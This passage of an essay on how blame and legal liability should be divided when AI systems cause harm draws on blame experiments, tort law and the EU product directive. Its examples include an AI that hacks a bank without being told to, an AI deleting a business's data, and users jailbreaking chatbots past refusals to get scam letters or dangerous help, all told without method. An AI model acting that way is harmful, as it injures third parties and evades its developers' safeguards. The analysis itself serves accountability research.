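People blamed Henry more than the AI in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has less freedom than a person to refuse an instruction. That would explain the second row well, and it would mean people were applying the control condition sensibly. It explains the last row less well, because nobody there had told the AI to hack anything. Those who think present AI systems cannot deserve blame will say the mistake in that row is the AI's 74, not Henry's 94.

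### What these experiments cannot show

None of these averages shows how much blame Henry deserves. When villagers all blamed a witch for a failed harvest, their agreement did not make them right, and a survey would have recorded their opinion without testing whether it was true.

Volunteers may also have understood "blame" in different ways. We can blame snow for a late train without thinking it did anything wrong, and some volunteers may have blamed the AI in that sense. But they did not treat blame and causation as identical. When Henry ordered the hacking, they rated the AI 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame.

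Experiments are more useful for exposing inconsistency. Participants gave Henry a blame score of 50 when he asked an AI to make money quickly and 49 when he merely mentioned his plans. If asking made him more blameworthy, the second score should have been clearly lower, but if it made no difference, it is hard to see why either score was near 50. Something has gone wrong, although the experiment doesn't show which score should change. Different people read each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. To call a pattern a mistake, we always need a moral argument about what should affect blame.

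### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In a 1988 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and told all participants the same odds of success. Participants thought worse of the decision when they heard that the patient had died. This is outcome bias, and it is a mistake because the surgeon had to decide before anyone knew the result.

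Outcome bias is easily confused with a philosophical puzzle called moral luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the pavement. Most of us blame him far more if he kills someone than if the pavement is empty, even though he had no control over who was walking past. Some philosophers accept that luck can make a person more blameworthy. Zimmerman denies this but accepts that the unlucky driver is responsible for more things, including a death. Neither side needs to say that the unlucky driver made a worse decision when he got into the car, so we can reject outcome bias without settling the puzzle.

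A bad outcome can be fair evidence of carelessness when we know little else. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. If we know only that a company had an incident last year, the chance that it is careless is about 91%. But if we know only that it had none, the chance is still about 48%. People tend to forget this second figure and praise companies that may have been lucky. Once we have a company's test results and emails, we should rely on those, because they show much more directly how careful it was.

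One way to check for outcome bias is to judge the decision before considering its outcome. For example, a company finds that its chatbot will write scam letters for anyone who asks, has a cheap filter ready, and launches without it. A reader can judge the launch on those facts, then see whether that judgment changes if Joan, a recipient, lost £40,000 or if her spam folder caught every message. The reader may reasonably think that the company owes Joan more in the first case, but its decision was equally bad in both.

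### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person operating it often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside rather than the machine.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on bad information that others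 could have improved.

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) tested whether potential jurors blame humans too much when automated systems are also involved in a failure. Participants judged a crash in which a partly self-driving car had handed control to its driver and, in another experiment, a racially biased bail decision that a person had made with the help of an algorithm. They put most of the fault on the human who took over, even when that person had very little chance of doing better. When one human handed control to another, they divided the fault equally. A further experiment suggested that teaching people about the problems with such handovers might reduce the bias.

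Other evidence is mixed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a survey of almost 5,000 people, who blamed human drivers more than intelligent cars when both had made mistakes. Carro and Lagnado cite other research on self-driving cars in which people blamed the machine more. People also seem to notice when someone had little to do with a harm. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) found that people blamed drivers and soldiers less when they were less involved, and blamed others more.

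Another error is to assume that the person closest to the harm is always a scapegoat. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers badly. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. It was fair to blame the driver, but Uber was also to blame for its poor supervision.

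In most cases of deliberate misuse, the nearest person is the user, and someone like Neil deserves the blame he gets. Blaming the nearest person is more likely to be a mistake when that person is an employee. The woman who sued OpenAI over her stalker alleges that a reviewer restored his account a day after an automated system shut it down. If that reviewer had five minutes and could see only a few lines of the conversation, most of the fault would lie with whoever arranged the work that way. An investigator can check this by writing down what the person could see, how long they had and what they were allowed to do, and then finding out who set those limits.

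### Blaming the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two cases of accidental harm. The participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and the AI itself. More than a third gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Whether they did so had little to do with how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

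The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. In one case, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to a chatbot. The company trains the chatbot on the file, other users get long extracts out of it, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. One participant's answers changed like this:

| | With the AI included | If the other shares kept their proportions | The participant's second answer |
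|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| Friend | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – |

The author's share of the blame more than doubled, although he had done nothing new, while the company's share fell. If the chatbot was at fault for repeating private text, the company that trained it on private text is the natural one to consider next.

Among the answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. Much of this shift occurs because the remaining shares have to add up to 100%. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 27%.

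In another case, an AI deleted a business's data. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault and did not want to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". But companies are rarely directly involved in what their AI systems do, so this reasoning would excuse nearly all of them. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this habit "moral outsourcing", which means attributing to a machine a choice that people made.

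Blaming the machine can still be useful. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that AI systems cannot be responsible, but they think the complaints can show investigators where to look. Someone who says "I don't know how it works" may have found a failure to explain the system. Someone who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may have found that it gave people too little control. "It should never allow that" suggests that the system crossed a moral line and that someone should ask who let it. The mock jurors' answers give some support to this view. They blamed the AI in nearly 40% of their judgements about the two cases in which the company had contributed to the harm, but in only 16% and 10% of those about the other two. They may have been partly blaming the company when they blamed the AI, or just have noticed that the AI did more damage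 in the cases where they blamed it more often.

Killoran and Park also discuss a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. Families allege that it denied care doctors had approved, using an algorithm it knew was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every decision. If so, it is inaccurate to say "the algorithm refused my mother's treatment", but we still need to know how freely the reviewers could disagree with it.

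A good check is to rewrite the accusation with people as the subject. "The AI deleted the files" becomes "somebody built an AI that could delete files without asking, and somebody gave it the password". We can then ask whether either person was careless. If neither was, there may be a real responsibility gap, but we should not assume one before looking.

### Letting a second culprit excuse the first

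In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and war. People blamed whoever had broken a rule, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. Blame isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, but they seem to have treated it as one.

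Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they added the AI's developer to Henry's story. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer had released it anyway to beat competitors. People gave the developer an average of 78 for blame, but Henry's score stayed at about 87. In the version where Henry only asked for money, the developer had done too little safety testing, and Henry had gone shopping and left the AI running. The developer scored 82, and Henry scored 36, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment. The AI's blame did not change significantly in either version.

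The drop from 50 to 36 is surprising, because leaving the AI unsupervised should have made Henry look worse. But the earlier story also said that he wanted the money for a political campaign, and the new one did not. In the first experiment, which also left out the campaign, he scored 45, so adding the developer may have lowered his score by less than the full 14 points. There is also a good reason to blame him less. Hearing that proper tests could have revealed the danger may have reminded people that finding it was the developer's job, not his.

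The last experiment is harder to explain away. Its story had no developer but described the AI as two pieces of software, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When Henry had only asked for money, his blame fell to 28. He had typed the same request and known no more about what would follow. People seem to have blamed him less because the story had more things to blame.

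No published experiment seems to have varied whether the user got around a safeguard, so we don't know how a jailbreak affects people's judgement of a developer. In a simple test, half the volunteers could read that Neil got his scam messages by asking, and the other half that he got them by lying after two refusals. A second pair of stories could vary whether the company had ignored a warning about that lie. If people who read that Neil had lied excused the careless company as readily as the careful one, they would be making this mistake.

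One party's wrongdoing should change how much we blame another only if it affected what the other knew, intended or could control. If a developer hid a danger from its users, for example, that may excuse a user who stumbled into it. You can check your judgment of a case by telling one friend only what the user did and another only what the developer did, then asking each for a verdict. If your verdict on either party is much milder than your friend's, you have probably let the other party's wrongdoing excuse them.

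### Thinking that it was obvious all along

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. He asked them all to estimate how likely each possible ending had been, and those who knew the result rated it as more likely than the others did. This effect, called hindsight bias, distorts our view of what people could have foreseen, while outcome bias distorts our view of how good their decision was. The two often occur together.

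Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 how much hindsight can affect judgments of negligence. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others heard that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them called the decision negligent. A procedure meant to correct the bias made no significant difference, so reminding ourselves to be fair probably isn't enough.

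Carro and Lagnado's ratings of foresight may have the same problem. Nearly everyone who reads about Henry learns in the first sentence that somebody has hacked the bank, and only afterwards rates how well he or the developer could have foreseen it. The developer that had run the tests scored 81 for foresight, and the one that had not tested enough scored 62. The gap makes sense, but both scores may be too high.

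A better check is to have people judge the case without knowing the outcome. Suppose a court wanted to know whether OpenAI's staff should have recognised Jesse Van Rootselaar as a danger in June 2025. It could mix her conversations from that time with a hundred others that the same system had flagged, remove the names, and ask trained reviewers which users they would report to the police. The reviewers should not know whether any of the users, or how many, went on to hurt anyone. If most reviewers picked her, it would be hard to say that the danger was clear only afterwards. If they picked thirty harmless users at least as often as her, we should be slower to blame the staff, though we could still question the rule they had to follow.

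Records from before the harm are even better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know what would happen. If some employees did want to call the police about Van Rootselaar at the time, as the victims' lawyers say, hindsight cannot explain their concern. Companies sometimes complain of hindsight even when such records exist. xAI had listed sexual deepfakes as a risk, so it could fairly make that complaint only about how many were made.

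## Dividing responsibility among several parties and deciding what follows

In one version of Neil's fraud, a shop ran the chatbot on another company's model and had switched off the output filter to save money. Suppose also that the model's developer had known for six months that a simple lie like Neil's worked, and had done nothing. Neil, the shop and the developer are then all at fault for Joan's loss of £40,000. Even after judging each of them separately, we still need to work out how their responsibilities are related and which of them should repay her.

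### Is blame a fixed sum?

Zimmerman distinguished being fully responsible for a harm from being solely responsible for it, and Kiener builds on that distinction. Two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment are both fully responsible for the death. If a third had fired too, the first two would be no less guilty, because their own conduct would have been the same. Zimmerman rejected the common assumption that each harm carries a fixed amount of blame, so that more blame for one party means less for another.

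The case is harder if both bullets were needed to kill the victim. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to their contribution to it. Kiener replies that responsibility still need not be divided like a pie, because causing part of an outcome differs from partly causing it. Two vandals who each smash one window have each caused part of the damage, whereas the two snipers have each partly caused a single death, and each must answer for all of it.

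Bernstein thinks that how responsible each sniper is depends on what causation is. If causing a death means supplying the force that brings it about, each sniper supplied only some of the force and is less responsible than a killer whose bullet was enough on its own. If it means making a difference to whether the victim dies, each is more responsible than a sniper whose partner's bullet would have killed the victim anyway, because each could have saved the victim by not firing.

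Joan lost her money because Neil lied, the model treated the lie as true, and no filter caught the result. We may blame the shop more or less depending on how much the missing filter contributed. But the developer's guilt does not reduce the shop's, because the shop would deserve just as much blame if no test could have revealed the model's weakness.

On Kiener's view, a rival company whose chatbot would also have written the letters does not have to answer for Joan's loss, because it did nothing to cause it. It may still be just as careless as the companies that caused the loss.

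### When too many people are responsible

Kiener argued in 2024 that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people, not a responsibility gap. In his view, someone must answer for a harm if they helped cause it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything they should have done.

Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver told the parents that this was unfortunate but nothing to do with him, we would be appalled. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener explains this with an idea from John Gardner, who thought that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason remains a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow.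 The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit a child, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

Many people contribute to what an AI system does, and each has some duty to guard against harm. Engineers train the model, testers look for weaknesses, designers decide what warnings people see, and managers set the release date. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because we cannot practically demand answers from all of them, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

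The dilemma is less severe when some people are much more responsible than others. Kiener says that we may approach the most responsible people first, and in Joan's case that means Neil, followed by whoever switched off the filter. The dilemma is more serious when hundreds of people each contributed a little. Kiener suggests that one of them could then volunteer to answer for the harm. The volunteer would already bear some responsibility, and volunteering would let others question that person without being unfair.

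Kiener argues that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear why we would also need blame, though an inquiry that uncovers fault may still justify blame. This is a reply to the objection that people who worry about responsibility gaps want someone to blame, and that an explanation is a poor substitute. The reply is persuasive for the lorry driver, but much less so for a shop that switched off a filter to save money, because Joan, like Priya's guests, can fairly want an admission of wrongdoing.

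The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the related problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he warns that if everyone is responsible for a failure, probably nobody will do anything about it.

Thompson thinks we usually give up on finding responsible individuals too soon. An official can't excuse herself by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because that would also excuse each person who might have replaced her, and nobody would be responsible. An executive also can't excuse himself by saying he didn't foresee a subordinate's exact mistake if he was rewarding staff for finishing quickly and should have expected mistakes of that kind.

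He accepts that this has a limit, because each person's errors may still look small beside the disaster they jointly produced. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes when necessary. If they neglect this, we will know whom to blame next time. They need to be independent but also know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside it.

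The developer could make one named person responsible for every report of a trick that works, and give that person the power to delay a release. The shop could require a named manager to approve any change to its filters. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everybody shares responsibility for noticing such problems and for making sure that somebody has the task of solving them. Because it includes assigning the work to a particular person, Apel's shared duty is more practical than the kind Thompson feared.

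### Blame, payment and prevention

We now have to decide three things about Joan's case: how much blame each party deserves, who should pay her, and who must stop this from happening again. The answers may differ. Neil is the most to blame, but he may have no money and he can't repair the model. The developer is much less to blame, but only the developer can retrain the model for everyone who uses it.

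Payment also differs from blame because the amount is fixed. Joan lost £40,000, so she should receive £40,000 in total, not £40,000 from each of the three parties, although each was fully responsible. A court therefore has to divide the payment among them, even though it cannot divide the blame in the same way.

Suppose it puts 70% of the fault on Neil, 20% on the shop and 10% on the developer. The table shows what happens under three schemes.

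| Scheme | Everyone can pay | Neil has no money | Neil has no money and both businesses took due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays a percentage share | Neil £28,000, shop £8,000, developer £4,000 | Shop £8,000, developer £4,000; Joan loses £28,000 | Joan loses £40,000 |
| Each is liable for the whole | The same, once they have settled up among themselves | Shop £26,667, developer £13,333 | Joan loses £40,000 |
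| The shop is liable without fault | Shop pays £40,000 and reclaims it from Neil | Shop £40,000 | Shop £40,000 |

In the second scheme, Joan can demand the full £40,000 from either the shop or the developer and leave them to argue about who owes what. If the two businesses split Neil's unpaid £28,000 in proportion to their fault, as in the table, the shop bears twice as much of it as the developer.

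### Percentage shares

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), most American states divide damages according to each party's percentage of fault. This seems fair to the shop, which pays only for its own part in the fraud. But it is hard on Joan if Neil has no money, because she can't collect his share and so bears the largest loss, though she did nothing wrong.

The percentages also make each party's bill depend on how badly the others behaved, so a business that fails to guard against criminals would pay less the worse the criminals behaved. If the user had been a 13-year-old playing a prank that he never expected to work, a court might put only 25% of the fault on him, 50% on the shop and 25% on the developer. The shop's bill would rise from £8,000 to £20,000, although it had done the same thing.

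In 2000, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many American courts, recommended a rule that avoids this problem. Anyone liable for failing to protect a person against the specific risk of a deliberate wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. Under that rule, the shop and the developer could not use Neil's 70% share to reduce what Joan receives, provided they had a duty to protect her from fraud.

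### Each party liable for the whole

Lawyers call the second scheme joint and several liability. Somebody has to bear the risk that Neil can't pay, and it is fairer to put it on businesses that were partly at fault than on a pensioner who was not.

The scheme can be harsh, however. If the shop also went bankrupt, the developer would owe Joan the full £40,000 despite bearing only 10% of the fault. Some American states therefore apply the scheme only to defendants whose share of the fault passes a threshold, often half. In Joan's case neither business would reach half, so she would again receive only £12,000. That is hard to defend, because the two businesses would fall below the threshold mainly by being compared with a fraudster.

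The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, treats solvency differently. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. This would spare a small business that had simply trusted its supplier. Our shop might not be dropped, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary says the law would treat a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A court would have to decide whether switching off a filter is a substantial modification.

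### No-fault liability

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, which responds to the attack on Hugging Face, argues that the party most able to prevent a harm should bear full responsibility for it, whether or not it was careless. That party would then spend its money on reducing harm rather than on paperwork to prove it was careful. One reader adds that negligence rules may discourage companies from looking for dangers, because what they find could later be used against them.

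This is the only one of the three schemes that repays Joan when both businesses took due care. But it charges a careful shop as much as a careless one for the same fraud. Shops still have a reason to take care, because doing so should reduce the number of frauds, but the cost of the remaining ones might lead a careful shop to stop offering the chatbot.

The scheme is therefore fairest if everyone treats the payment as a cost of doing business and not as a finding of blame. The essay would also extend liability to criminal law. Another reader objects that if his dog bites someone, he should pay for the stitches, but a court should not treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The objection seems right, because a conviction expresses blame that a careful company doesn't deserve.

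It can also be hard to decide who is best placed to prevent the harm. The essay's answer is whoever deploys the model. That works for our shop, which controlled the filter. It works less well for a hairdresser who puts a chatbot on her website, because she can't retrain it. If Neil had downloaded a model and run it on his own computer, he would be the deployer and the only person liable, and Joan would get nothing.

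Britain already has something like a no-fault scheme for this kind of fraud, paid for by banks. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000, with the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank normally paying half each. Joan would probably get her £40,000 back this way unless she had been grossly careless. Banks are well placed to notice that a pensioner is suddenly sending her savings to a stranger. But if the banks pay and nobody asks the chatbot businesses to contribute, those businesses have no financial reason to switch the filter back on and retrain the model, so somebody still has to make them do it.

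### A jailbreaker who hurts someone else, or himself

The EU's new directive on defective products treats these two kinds of jailbreaker differently. (It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, because the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".)

Under Article 13 of the directive (Council of the European Union, 2024), a company whose defective product causes damage remains fully liable even if someone else's act contributed. Its liability may shrink or disappear if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive's introduction gives an example of each case: a third party who exploits a security weakness, and an owner who carelessly fails to install an update. A jailbreak that hurts someone other than the user looks much more like the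 third-party example.

According to the introduction, a purely financial loss like Joan's does not trigger liability. But suppose a man jailbreaks a chatbot to get help attacking his neighbour, and she ends up in hospital. If a defect in the chatbot contributed to her injuries, the company must compensate her in full. It can then try to recover some of the money from the attacker under national law.

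The neighbour would first have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A successful jailbreak would not prove this by itself. The court would consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The company would have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company targeted by Oscar, the engineer who spent two months finding a new jailbreak, might have that defence. It would be much harder to use once he had posted his method online, because the company still controls the chatbot and can update it.

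A company cannot use its contract with a user, including its terms of use, to escape liability under the directive if that user is injured. If the liable companies are bankrupt, governments may set up compensation schemes, preferably without using public money.

People who remove a model's safeguards can become liable too. Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. But the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave away a model with its refusals removed would probably owe nothing under it, even if he had done as much harm as someone who sold one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, has drafted a model bill for American states that also singles out substantial alterations by people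 other than the developer.

### The American defence of misuse

American companies often argue that somebody misused their product, as OpenAI did in *Raine v. OpenAI*. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, this could be a complete defence, but it is hard to prove. Under the Californian jury instruction reprinted in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, the misuse must have been so "highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Jailbreaks will rarely meet this test, because developers already train their models to resist them and forbid them in their terms of use.

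Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability*, jurors may consider misuse that was a substantial factor in the harm when they assess the fault of the injured person or of third parties. So a stranger's jailbreak may reduce what a Californian company pays, even if the jailbreak was foreseeable. Article 13 would not allow this reduction in the EU.

*Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991) shows how much this can matter. Somebody attacked a customer in a Californian bar's car park, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar for its poor security and 5% on the customer. Californian law makes each defendant liable for all of the victim's financial losses, but only for its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, so the bar paid 20% of those damages. Under a rule like Article 13, the attacker's 75% would not have reduced what the bar owed.

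In an ordinary negligence case, a Californian company may also argue that a third party's later misconduct relieves it of responsibility. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the company must prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find the misconduct highly unusual or extraordinary, a test that Neil's lie would not pass.

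Some American authorities do not treat misuse as a separate defence. Under the American Law Institute's newer summary of product law, misuse may instead be relevant to whether the product was defective, what caused the harm and whether the injured person was at fault (PropertyCasualty360, 2014). This is a better model for moral judgement, because calling something misuse does not settle whether the company should have prevented it.

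### Is the distinction fair?

The same careless company could owe the injured neighbour full compensation but an injured jailbreaker only half. The company is equally to blame in both cases, so the best defence of this difference rests on the victims' claims rather than on what the company deserves. The neighbour had no part in the jailbreak and no chance to avoid it. But if Ben, the curious student, persuades a chatbot to help with a dangerous stunt after it has warned him and refused, and he then breaks his leg, it seems fair for him to bear some of the cost.

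Companies may object, with some reason, that the rule about third parties is too severe, since a small defect could leave a company paying for a massacre. Full payment is easier to defend when the company can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, which the victims of an attack can't do. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest disasters, and a bankrupt company can't compensate victims. A limit on liability might then keep useful products on sale, but the directive does not let governments impose one, and any limit would leave some innocent people without full compensation unless a public or industry fund covered the rest.

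The rule about injured people is fair only if courts assess a person's actual fault. If breaking the terms of use automatically reduced compensation for Leah, the 15-year-old in despair, the company would owe least to the users it had most reason to protect. Article 13 allows a reduction for the injured person's fault but doesn't require one whenever someone breaks the terms, and a court could find that Leah had little or no fault.

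Responsibility is harder to divide when the person harmed is an adult in a crisis. In *Reeves*, the House of Lords halved the compensation for the death of the man in the police cell because he was of sound mind and had chosen to end his life. Some people will think this respects him as an adult, while others will think it punishes his family for the act that the police had a duty to prevent. Even if a court reduces the compensation a company owes, the company's duty to repair its safeguard should not shrink, because the next person in a crisis will depend on that safeguard.
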